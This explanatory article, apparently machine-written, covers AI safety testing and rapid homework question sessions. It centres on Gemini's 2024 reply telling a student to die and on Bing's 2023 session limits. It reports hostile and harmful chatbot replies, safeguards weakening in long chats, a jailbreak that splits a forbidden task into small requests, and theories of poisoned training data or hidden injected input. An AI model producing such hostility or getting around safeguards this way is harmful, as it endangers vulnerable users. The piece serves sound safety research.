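# Rapid copy-paste question sessions and the safety testing of AI assistants

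## Pasted question runs and how assistants are tested for safety

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a chat program built around a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge body of text to write replies one small piece at a time. One familiar use, especially among students, is to paste in a question from a worksheet or online quiz, copy out the answer and paste in the next question. A *question run* is a session like this, in which the user sends many separate questions in quick succession, usually pasted, and explains little about who is asking or why.

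In most published safety tests, a tester tries to draw a harmful answer out of the model, often with one message written for that purpose. Nobody in an ordinary homework session is trying to do that, but the model can still produce one. In November 2024, a long homework session with Google's Gemini ended with a message telling the student to die. It is unclear whether that was a freak event or a sign of a problem the usual tests miss.

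### What counts as a question run

The unit of counting is the *turn*, one user message and the assistant's reply. Two kinds of message are typical. A *pasted question* is copied from a worksheet, quiz or web page and often includes leftover text, such as a question number, point value or lettered answer options. In a *command-only turn*, the user only tells the assistant to change or extend its last answer.

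In an invented session of six turns, a student opens with "Question 11 (2 points) Which organelle produces most of a cell's ATP?" and four lettered options. The student then sends "Question 12 (2 points) True or false: osmosis requires energy from the cell" and "Question 13 (5 points) Explain how a vaccine produces immunity." The last answer looks too brief for five points, so the student sends "add more" and then "put in paragraph form". The sixth message comes from another worksheet: "Question 1 (2 points) Which two household cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed?" A researcher with the log could count every feature that makes this session a question run.

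| Feature | What to count | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Turns in the session | 6 |
| Pasted questions | Share of turns with a question copied from elsewhere | 4 of 6 |
| Command-only turns | Share of turns that only order a change to the last answer | 2 of 6 |
| Purpose | Messages that tell who is asking or why | 0 |
| Changes of topic | Turns that leave the previous subject | 1, or 3 if each biology question is its own topic |
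| Reaction to the answers | Messages that thank, object, or take up something the assistant asked | 0 |

There is no agreed number of turns at which a chat becomes a question run. The sixth message shows why the missing purpose matters for safety. Its question is harmless, even useful, on a home-safety quiz, but someone planning to hurt a housemate could send the same words. The only hint of a quiz is the "(2 points)", which anyone can type.

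Researchers have counted several of these features in *usage logs*, which are records of real conversations between users and an assistant. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) sorted 142,526 messages that 309 cybersecurity students sent to an AI tutor over a semester. Pasted context made up 12.2% of them and non-sequiturs 0.5%. Pasted text in a cybersecurity course may just as well be an error message as a question, so the 12.2% is not an estimate of pasted questions. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) shows a better way to spot them. It found identical wording in several students' chats for one assignment, which suggests that the instructor had written it. Students in that study ignored the assistant's questions and suggestions about a quarter of the time, typically by asking something unrelated.

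Pasted questions and long sessions do not necessarily go together. In the cybersecurity log, 53.7% of conversations had three messages or fewer from the student. *What the submission does not show* (2026), which examined 59 chat logs of students doing mathematics, found a median of 4.5 prompts in logs dominated by requests to solve the problem, against 7 where students mostly asked for explanations and 8.5 where they mostly checked their own ideas. A definition that requires both pasting and a long session will therefore pick out fewer sessions than one that requires only one of them. However, multiple-choice questions were among the tasks that predicted continued use in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates.

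### How earlier turns enter the next reply

A chat model does not, by itself, remember a conversation. OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent and stateless in its developer documentation, meaning nothing carries over unless it is sent again. At each turn, the software around the model sends it the new message along with all the earlier messages and replies, and the model writes its next reply as a continuation of the whole.

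Companies now offer to store the conversation history on their own servers so developers don't have to resend it. The old text is still part of the input, and OpenAI bills for it again on every turn.

A little arithmetic shows what this means for a question run. Models measure text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Suppose every pasted question has *q* tokens and every reply has *a* tokens. At turn *n* the input is then

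*nq* + (*n* − 1)*a* tokens.

If each question is 60 tokens long and each reply is 300 (invented but plausible figures), the model's input grows from 60 tokens at the first turn to 14,100 by turn 40. The new question makes up 60 of those tokens, less than half a percent, while the model's own earlier answers make up 11,700, or 83%. GPT-4o, now an old OpenAI model, could hold the whole session without dropping anything, since it would fill about a ninth of the model's 128,000-token limit for input and output together.

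Earlier questions and answers in a session can affect the model's next reply. Sometimes they help the model interpret a question, since one about toxins is more likely to be homework when it follows a dozen others about biology. They can also hurt, because a mistake at turn 5 is still in the input at turn 40, and after a long run of quick, obliging answers the model may continue the pattern. Experiments are needed to determine how strong these effects are.

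Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for Claude developers, explains that the earlier assistant turns in a conversation history need not come from Claude. A researcher can therefore write forty turns of homework questions and answers, put them before any question, and examine only the reply that follows.

### How developers train assistants to help and to refuse

Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, which gives it broad knowledge. A second stage, post-training, teaches it to behave as an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward outputs that fit people's preferences and penalize those that do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls the method effective but warns that pushing too hard for human approval can make a model flattering or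 deceptive. Developers also train models on hostile prompts so that they refuse dangerous requests even when a user disguises them. Companies write down the behavior they want. In post-training, Anthropic aims for the conduct described in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and OpenAI trains its models to reason before they answer, partly so that they can follow its written policies. A model that refused every question mentioning poison would be useless to the student with the home-safety quiz, so developers try to measure refusals of harmless requests as well as answers to dangerous ones.

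### The main kinds of safety test

In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave badly. The record of one attempt is called a red-team transcript. The method's strength is that attackers can adapt to the system they are testing. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test results published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the outside firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks out of the model. The firm reported eleven possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the forbidden task into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, and had hidden the overall goal. These attempts somewhat resemble a question run, which also consists of separate requests with no stated purpose, but the testers' requests all served one goal.

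Red teaming is better at finding faults than at showing there are none. The *International AI Safety Report* stresses that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, and adds that the result can change with who is on the team, what instructions they are given and how many rounds of attacks they run.

A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies as safe or harmful. The *harm rate* is the share of replies or conversations in which the model produces a harmful output, though results can also be reported as the share that are safe. The simplest benchmarks are single-turn, meaning the model replies to one prompt with no earlier conversation. Anthropic runs such prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful prompts on its own, and to 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where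 the company's standing instructions precede every chat. A matching set of sensitive but legitimate prompts checks for needless refusals, which came to 0% on its own and 0.34% on the website. The refusal rate counts only whether the model declined to engage, so it would miss a wrong or insulting answer to a harmless question.

Multi-turn tests replace the single prompt with a conversation. The tester is often a *user simulator*, a model that plays the user. In Anthropic's version, policy experts write a persona with goals and tactics, and an older Claude model plays it, steering gradually toward harm. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, works similarly, with 1,300 dialogues at each of four fixed lengths (one, three, five and seven turns). Seven turns would cover most of the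 conversations in the cybersecurity log, but not an evening of forty questions. In all these dialogues, however, the simulator has instructions to push toward a particular harm.

Models' scores on single prompts only partly match their scores in conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) ranked models on both and found a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. One model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, came third on single prompts and eighth in conversations. Anthropic's reviewers observed something similar in long conversations, where Claude sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

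Some tests do begin with real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that represent difficult examples from its production data. The company chose cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This choice makes sense for improving a model, but the results don't measure how the model does on an ordinary run of quiz questions.

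Another method is *monitoring* after release, in which automated systems track a model's behavior in use and can limit it. Unlike the other methods, monitoring covers question runs at the rate they occur in actual use. OpenAI continues to monitor the same harm categories after launch. Outsiders see much less of this work than of the benchmarks. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks.

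### Two questions that are easy to run together

The claim that assistants are undertested on question runs combines two claims. The first is that such sessions are rarer in safety tests than in use, which can be checked by counting. If it is true, there is a *distribution mismatch*, a difference between the mix of inputs in a test and the mix the system receives in use. The second is that question runs produce failures the tests miss. People mistakenly move from one claim to the other without noticing.

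Safety tests could well contain few runs of homework questions without being weaker for it. Testers deliberately choose many hard cases, much as engineers crash cars at speeds few commuters reach. If a model resists a determined attacker for forty turns, it may also handle forty questions about cells and vaccines safely.

Failures in pasted question runs may differ from those that attack tests look for. An attack test checks whether the model gives in to a harmful request. A worksheet contains no such request, so a scoring rule that looks for the requested harm would detect little. Instead, the model might produce a hostile message nobody asked for, give worse answers as the run goes on, or answer a dangerous question because twenty harmless ones came before it. Even a test with exactly the right share of homework could miss a failure that is rare enough.

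Testing the second claim requires putting the same question to the same model twice, once alone and once at the end of a long run, because counting sessions will not settle it. *TurnWise* (2026) does this for general answer quality by comparing a model's reply in a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single prompt. A win rate below 50% means that the conversational replies are worse. A safety version would compare harm rates. If the rates were equal over enough trials, the run itself would add no measurable danger, even if benchmarks rarely included such runs.

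## The Gemini homework conversation of November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for coursework on aging in November 2024 when the chatbot told him to die. His sister Sumedha posted screenshots on Reddit with a link to the conversation, according to the Australian trade magazine Information Age. The link opened the whole session, so anyone could check the news reports against it. Stories of this kind often rely on only a screenshot or two.

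A saved copy of the page, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), contains 20 user messages and 20 replies. It has a publication date, 13 November, but no times for individual messages, so we can't tell whether the questions came in quick succession. The session looks like a question run in every other way.

### The session from first message to last

| Message | What the user sent | What Gemini replied |
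|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essay question on retirement income, with three paragraphs of prose to restate in lay terms | A list of challenges and remedies under headings |
| 2–3 | The last answer pasted back, with orders to put it in paragraph form and then to work in three terms | Rewritten versions |
| 4–5 | Essay question on financial exploitation, again with prose, then an order for paragraph form | Three reasons, then the same reasons as a paragraph |
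| 6–8 | "Add more", three times | Nearly the same paragraph, a little longer each time |
| 9 | Multiple-choice item on psychological abuse | A wrong answer |
| 10 | Request to define self-esteem | A definition with advice for social workers |
| 11 | True/false item on a benefits program | "False", with an explanation |
| 12 | Essay question on preventing elder abuse, with four paragraphs of prose | A short essay |
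| 13–18 | Five quiz items, four of them on abuse, and an open question about memory | Ordinary answers |
| 19 | Request to define three kinds of attention "concisely" | Three one-sentence definitions |
| 20 | Two true/false items in one paste | The message telling him to die |

In the first eight messages, the student used Gemini as a writing aid. Six of these were command-only turns, though all but one of the six also included the text he wanted changed. He then seems to have worked through an online quiz in order. The question numbers in the pasted text are 5, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15 and 16, and the open questions in messages 12, 14 and 19 fall where questions 6, 8 and 14 would be, so only question 12 is missing between 5 and 16.

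He explained his purpose only in message 10, where he mentioned a gerontology course with a focus on social work. He never thanked Gemini, and he complained only once, in message 8, when he told it not to replace his semicolon with a comma as it had done earlier.

The last message begins with a statement about children who live in households headed by a grandparent, followed by "Question 15 options: TrueFalse". The heading of question 16, worth one point, comes next, then the word "Listen" and several blank lines. The message ends with a second true/false statement, that people's social networks expand as they age. It contains no instruction, but the true/false items in messages 11, 15 and 17 also had none and got normal answers. The second quiz item and the stray "Listen" were new.

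The reply answers neither question. It opens with "This is for you, human", calls the reader worthless and a burden to others in a series of short, parallel sentences, and ends with a request that they die.

### A wrong answer and some recycled prose

In message 9, the student asked which of four descriptions fits psychological or emotional abuse. The right answer is c, which covers harassment, threats to abandon the person and intimidation. Gemini chose b, which describes using an older person's resources for the caregiver's benefit, and said that financial exploitation is a form of psychological abuse. The student didn't object and next asked for a definition of self-esteem. It is unclear whether he submitted the wrong answer.

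The mistake is clear from the later quiz items, which use the same four descriptions. Gemini matched neglect, physical abuse and financial abuse correctly. For financial abuse, in message 18, it chose the description about money for the second time, and it never chose the one about harassment.

Messages 4 to 8 were all about financial exploitation, which may have biased the answer to message 9 toward money. Testers could easily check this on any model by comparing its error rate on the question alone with its error rate after the first eight exchanges. The error doesn't seem to have affected later answers, since Gemini got the financial abuse item right nine turns later.

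The other detail is in message 12, where part of the prose the student pasted reads as if a chatbot had written it. The writer remarks, "while I cannot personally feel emotions", and later adds that it cannot have personal experiences. One paragraph before that remark, the writer lists "spending time with friends and family" among its own activities. The most likely explanation is that the student had combined answers from earlier chatbot sessions. Messages 2, 3 and 5 are also mostly Gemini's own words, which the student sent back for editing. A researcher who treated everything on the user's side of this log as human writing would misjudge how the student writes.

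### What the student and Google said

In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Reddy said that the reply had scared him for more than a day and that he had done nothing to incite it. In a follow-up interview, CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, he added that he had used the tool several times before without trouble. The transcript is consistent with his claim that he did not incite the reply, since he never asks in it for an insult, a role-play or a sample of abusive speech.

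Google told CBS that large language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses and that this was one of them. It said the reply violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs. The reply was nonsensical as an answer to question 16, but it is fluent and consistent when read on its own. The siblings told CBS that the message could push someone over the edge if they were alone and considering self-harm.

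Google told Information Age that the reply appeared to be "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation". The company was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the chat while it investigated, but that wouldn't protect a student who started a new one. Google gave no details of any wider fix, and it did not respond when CBS asked whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

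No technical explanation seems to have followed. eWeek reported in December 2024 that Google had given no specifics about how the message could have come about. The financial filings of its parent company, Alphabet, add no explanation either. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alphabet had warned of this general type of risk before the homework reply, and in its next filing it changed the passage without adding anything specific to that type. Across the companies studied, only about 1% of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the incident.

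Google was slightly more open about a later problem. Between June and early August 2025, users reported sessions in which Gemini repeated statements such as "I am a failure", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. PC Gamer quoted a Google manager calling this an "annoying infinite looping bug". That explains little, but there were at least several cases to compare.

CBS News reported on a wrongful-death suit in which a family alleges that Gemini directed 36-year-old Jonathan Gavalas to kill himself in October 2025. Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son* presents the 2024 homework reply as a warning that Google already had. The suit describes weeks of immersive conversation rather than a homework session, but it might still bring Google's internal records of the 2024 case into court.

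### Could it have been chance?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same input can therefore lead to different replies, and with enough users some very unlikely ones will appear. If one reply in 100 million were hostile and a chatbot wrote 50 million replies a day (both invented figures), somebody would get a hostile reply every two days on average. Only the first few hostile words need to be improbable, because the model is then continuing a hostile text and further abuse becomes likely.

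To test this, a researcher would load the first 19 exchanges into the same model and send message 20 many thousands of times, then do the same with an equally long chat about something else. Chance would be the best explanation if hostile replies were equally rare in both, whereas a higher rate after the student's messages would mean that something in them mattered. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and it would be difficult now. The model seems to have been Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die after helping them*, and Google has since replaced it. Outsiders also couldn't copy the instructions and filters that Google's app used with the model.

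People who opened the shared link and continued the conversation came closest to replicating the reply. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that when a user wrote "But I don't want to" on 15 November, Gemini produced several drafts, some of which again encouraged the user to die. These drafts provide little evidence about the original reply, because their input already included the hostile message.

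PPC Land also quoted a user called sasuke_420, who said the bad replies came up "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space". A space at the end of a message can change how the software splits the text into tokens, so it could have contributed. A high rate would also suggest that the replies weren't pure chance. However, the article gives no counts, and the same user reported that the problem disappeared after waiting a short time or switching accounts. PPC Land treats the behavior as independently verified, but its account is inconsistent. It describes all three drafts as harmful in one place, but elsewhere it says the third offers crisis resources.

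### Did the earlier messages matter?

Eleven of the 20 messages concern abuse, neglect or financial exploitation. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that Gemini had failed to answer the question and instead produced content based on the conversation's negative theme. In *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, an early report for Tom's Hardware, Morales objected that the prompts had nothing to do with death. That is broadly true, but Gemini's replies to messages 13 and 15 mention death as a possible result of mistreatment.

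A reader of that article proposed a more specific version, in which the model was giving an example of abusive speech to an older person but left out the introduction and quotation marks. The content fits reasonably well, since an abuser might plausibly call an elderly relative a burden. But Gemini had answered every earlier question about abuse by naming or describing it, never by acting it out, and the exchange just before the outburst was a dry one about attention. Replaying the conversation with questions about nutrition instead of abuse would show whether the theme made a difference, but no such replay seems to exist.

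An abusive caregiver would also be unlikely to address a relative as "human". That word is the best evidence for another theory, that the model was following a familiar story in which a machine takes orders until it turns on people. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that after the first stage of training, models are good at imitating character types that appear often in their training text. Anthropic likewise describes personas as an important kind of pattern that models learn by predicting text. Post-training is supposed to keep the model in the role of a helpful assistant, but the model may still be able to take on other roles.

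The session has some elements of such a story. The student gives repeated orders and never says thanks, and the prose in message 12 includes a speaker who cannot feel emotions. To test the theory, a researcher could replay the same questions with polite wording and without the chatbot's remarks about itself. The word "human" alone is weak evidence, because a hostile reply with another cause might also use it.

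*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on how Google's models behave under pressure. It put several companies' models through conversations in which the user kept rejecting their answers, and rated the replies for frustration. Google's Gemma, a family of models with downloadable weights, did worst. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with its 27-billion-parameter version reached a high rating, against less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The average score rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth, on a scale where 5 counts as high. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced spirals of self-criticism.

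This makes it more plausible that earlier turns could push a Google model toward emotional language, but it doesn't explain the homework reply. The student never rejected an answer, unless the complaint about punctuation or the repeated "add more" counts. The spirals were also directed at the model, while the 2024 message attacked the user.

The length of a chat could matter too, and Microsoft limited the number of questions per session in Bing's chatbot in February 2023. But the homework chat was not long by a model's standards. The saved copy has about 36,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 tokens at four characters each. In the forum thread attached to the Tom's Hardware article *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, a commenter found input limits of 128,000 to 2 million tokens for the related Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model's input therefore probably still included the beginning of the chat.

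Some people thought the student deserved the reply. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, one poster cited leftover text from the quiz page to argue that he was cheating on an online test, and said Gemini responded appropriately. Another replied that a model predicts text and feels no anger, and that telling a user to die is a design failure whatever the user did. The transcript doesn't show whether the course allowed AI help.

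Timing is a bigger problem for the cheating theory, because quiz labels had been appearing since message 11 and Gemini answered six labeled messages before its hostile final reply. That reply also doesn't mention a test, a rule or dishonesty. The theory would gain support if hostile replies became rarer when a researcher removed the labels, or when the user claimed to be a teacher checking an answer key. Nobody seems to have tested either change.

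### Planted text and hidden input

Other commenters suspected that somebody had sabotaged the training data by posting hostile text online, paired with an unusual phrase or pattern. A model trained on that text would then produce it whenever the phrase or pattern appeared. The message's polished, almost rehearsed style made people suspicious, but language models often write lists of parallel sentences.

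Proof would require finding the planted text in Google's training data, which outsiders can't search, or finding a trigger that reliably produces the reply. The trailing space is the only candidate so far. A trigger built into the model should still work from another account, unless that account was using a different version.

The theory of hidden user input more easily explains the strangeness of the reply. Commenters in the *Gemini AI tells the user to die* thread focused on the word "Listen", which one of them called a smoking gun for an uploaded audio file. Another pointed out that on the day of the transcript Google had begun letting paying subscribers attach files to a Gem, a customized version of Gemini. A file could in principle have contained the hostile text or an instruction to produce it. A third insisted that screenshots were missing and that the user must have asked for an example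 of verbal abuse, but the full transcript contains no such request.

"Listen" may simply be the label of a button for reading the question aloud. It appears between the heading of question 16 and the question itself, where a quiz page might put such a button, and anyone who selected both questions with a mouse would have copied the label too. The student denies any manipulation, and Google, which could check, called the reply a policy violation and never accused him of a trick. That makes hidden input unlikely, but only Google's record of everything the model received, including files and standing instructions, could rule it out.

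### How much one case can show

The case shows that Gemini's safeguards could let such a message through. According to CBS News, Google says Gemini has safety filters to prevent disrespectful or violent discussions and the encouragement of harmful acts. Yet the reply, which Google accepted as a real output, reached the student. This was a failure whichever explanation is right, because a filter that checks the model's output should have caught a message this blunt even if the user had hidden an instruction somewhere.

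The AI Incident Database lists the conversation as *Incident 845*, under exposure to toxic content, with two news reports. We can't tell from one case how often such replies happen without knowing how many similar sessions ended normally, and Google hasn't published that number. Milder failures, such as the wrong answer to message 9, are also less likely to become news.

The case also does not show that question runs are riskier than other chats. If students often use chatbots this way, many failures unrelated to the format will still happen during question runs. For example, if a third of all replies came from such sessions, about a third of random failures would occur in them too.

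Whether better testing would have caught the reply depends on how rare it was. If a failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, a test of 10,000 realistic homework sessions would miss the failure 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take about three million sessions. The number of sessions required is one reason researchers have developed targeted searches for rare behavior with ordinary prompts. But if sasuke_420 was right that the reply came up "pretty often" under the right conditions, a few hundred replays of this conversation would probably have caught it.

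## Bing's limit on questions per session in February 2023

In February 2023, 21 months before Google had to explain a single hostile reply, Microsoft found that its new chatbot behaved differently in long sessions. The company had just added the chatbot, which was built on GPT-4, to its Bing search engine. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 to the public. The first users were a select group in more than 169 countries.

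On 15 February 2023, about a week after the new Bing launched, Microsoft reviewed testers' experience in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. The review was mostly positive, and 71% of the testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. But Microsoft also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its "designed tone".

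Microsoft suggested two causes. One was that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering. The other was that the model sometimes copies the user's tone, so a hostile user may get hostile replies. The company said the second problem took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't run into it.

The cause matters a lot for a student with a worksheet. Fifteen polite quiz questions could be enough to confuse the model, which might then answer the wrong question. Tone copying is much less of a threat, because quiz questions have hardly any tone to copy. Microsoft published no counts for either problem. The sessions that reached the newspapers were emotional ones. In the best known, which Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love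 with him. Mollman also quotes Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, who said that very long sessions could make answers less accurate. Inaccurate answers would affect students more often than emotional outbursts, and students would be less likely to notice them.

### Five turns per session

On 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, announcing the change in a post in its series *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the earlier conversation had to be cleared to avoid confusing the model.

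A limit of five questions per session has little effect on someone pasting in a list of questions, because most of the questions don't depend on earlier ones. A 40-question worksheet takes eight sessions and stays within the daily limit. Commands such as "add more" are the exception, because a new session has no earlier answer to extend.

Microsoft justified the limit by saying that, in its own usage data, the "vast majority" of users found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson also told Fortune that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*). It is unclear whether these counts include Bing's messages as well as the user's. If they do, 50 messages are 25 turns.

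The longest 1% of conversations can also make up more than 1% of the chatbot's output. If the average conversation had 8 messages (an invented figure), a hundred conversations would contain 800 messages, and the one long conversation would account for at least 50 of them, or 6%. None of these figures separates homework from other uses, and early testers of a search engine may not behave like students with a quiz due soon.

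### How the limit rose again

Users wanted longer chats back, and Microsoft soon began raising the limit. On 21 February it allowed 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*. By 8 March the limit was 10 and 120, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*. It reached 15 and 150 later that month, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported the rise to 30 turns per session and 300 per day on 1 June, three and a half months after the first limit.

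In the meantime, Microsoft had added a turn counter and a choice of tones, and said it had fixed some behaviors that made replies seem "defensive or adversarial". It doesn't seem to have published any comparison of short and long sessions before or after these changes, so we can't tell whether the model had become reliable at 30 turns or Microsoft had decided to accept the remaining risk.

In September 2023, some users asked for a limit of 40 or 50 turns for work such as research papers. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, replied that "nobody hits 30" (OnMSFT, *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30*, 2023). He said that by then the limit mostly slowed down bots and reminded people to start a new conversation for unrelated topics. His "nobody" is compatible with the earlier 1% figure if a 50-message conversation had only 25 turns.

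In January 2024, Microsoft removed the daily limit from the free version of the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit*. In April, Microsoft also removed the limit on turns per conversation for business customers.

### What Microsoft tested before launch

In its post of 21 February, Microsoft wrote that long and intricate sessions "are not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that finding such unusual uses was the reason for the public preview. The company had also admitted that it didn't fully foresee people chatting with Bing for entertainment, sometimes for two hours. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that these were things that "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

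According to a later account by Microsoft, dozens of experts spent hundreds of hours probing Bing's chat function before its release, and they considered ordinary users as well as malicious ones. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of its safety work last updated that April, adds that people who weren't posing as attackers also tested the features extensively.

In the same document, Microsoft explains how it measured how often harmful content appeared. Experts wrote templates for conversations that could lead to a particular kind of harm, a user simulator ran them, and GPT-4 labeled the results. Microsoft calls this the updated method, so parts of it may be newer than the launch. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, an interview with the researcher who led the work on harmful content, includes an example template, a question about how to convince a sister that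 dating a certain kind of person is wrong, with blanks for the group and the objection. Wallach says the framework also covered ordinary use, and mentions conversations with several turns as one of the difficulties.

This kind of template is better for checking whether the chatbot will agree with a prejudice than for discovering that it starts behaving strangely at the seventeenth question of a monotonous session.

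Still, "impossible" is too strong, because a tester can send a chatbot fifteen questions in a row with a short script. The difficult part is thinking of doing so. Microsoft had already received a hint that something was wrong with the chatbot's tone. In November 2022, a user called Deepa Gupta posted on the company's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020. Matsakis (2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*) reports that Parakhin at first said there had been no such complaints, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

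Gupta's case, however, looks like an example of the tone problem and is not evidence about length, since fifteen neutral questions might not have produced rude replies. According to Mollman, the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to another robot, and the exchange then moved on to a threat to report it. Mollman notes that Fortune could not confirm the replies.

### OpenAI on long conversations

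In August 2025, OpenAI similarly admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI published this after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises.

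OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a new set of long test conversations, based on real situations and chosen because they were likely to make the model fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so if the 50% is a relative change, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI still calls the problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

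Outside researchers have found a similar weakness. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave parts of these conversations to newer models and scored the next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when they were given 350 more of the earlier messages. Some of the effects of length remained after the researchers allowed for the chatbot's behavior in earlier replies. But the extra messages came from the same troubled conversations, so they added emotional content as well as length.

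Microsoft cleared the earlier conversation because it confused the model, whereas OpenAI trains ChatGPT to pay more attention to earlier messages, since a request that looks ordinary may be dangerous after signs of distress. OpenAI also now keeps short safety notes that can carry a warning from one chat to the next. A forced restart every five turns would have discarded such warnings.

Neither approach resolves the case of the quiz question about household cleaners, because the earlier messages about cells and vaccines contain no warning signs.

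### Three meanings of "long"

A conversation's length can be measured by number of turns or by amount of text, and the two can differ. A student who pastes in a whole textbook chapter with one question sends a lot of text in a single turn. The cases that worried Microsoft and OpenAI often also involved emotional or provocative content, which doesn't depend on length, since a quarrel can take only four turns.

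| Conversation | Turns | Amount of text | Emotional or provocative content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing sessions in Microsoft's warning | 15 or more questions | Not published | In some, from users who provoked it |
| OpenAI's hotline example | "Many messages" | Not published | Suicidal intent |
| Gemini homework chat | 20 | About 9,000 tokens | Flat tone, though much of it was about abuse |
| Invented run of 40 questions | 40 | About 14,000 tokens | Almost none |

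A question run has many turns, a moderate amount of text, and little or no emotion. Some of the conversations behind the recent warnings were very different. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) went through more than a million words of Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts, roughly ninety times as much text as the run of 40 questions. For nearly a month, the chatbot had encouraged Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's warning may apply to both kinds of conversation, but we can learn little about question runs from conversations like Brooks's.

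Bing's figures are also hard to apply to other chatbots because Microsoft sent the model search results along with the question and the recent conversation. In Bing's first week, Microsoft already planned to quadruple the amount of search material for some factual questions. Fifteen questions to Bing could therefore give the model far more text than fifteen pasted into a plain chatbot. The limit reduced the number of turns and the amount of text, and also cut off quarrels, so it's impossible to tell from its effects which of the three had caused the trouble.

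Controlled experiments can vary one factor at a time. So far they give some reason to doubt that extra turns alone do much damage. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) found in *Is Length Really A Liability?* that adding neutral turns did not generally make three small models less accurate, but misleading turns increasingly hurt one of them.

The number of separate questions may matter more than the number of turns. When a student pastes in fifteen worksheet questions, the model can confuse the newest with the fourteen before it, which is the first problem Microsoft described. This is much less likely when all fifteen turns are spent planning one holiday, because they belong to a single task. Parakhin's advice to start a new conversation when the topic changes would be sensible for worksheet questions, but a student pasting from several worksheets would have to do so every few minutes.

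## Chat logs from university students

Advising students to start a new chat for each topic is useful only if they paste one worksheet after another into the same conversation. The best evidence of whether they do this is their own chat histories. Ammari and colleagues at Rutgers University put up flyers at a research university in the northeastern United States, offering undergraduates $10 to export their complete ChatGPT history. Twelve students did so in October 2023 and another 24 in January 2024.

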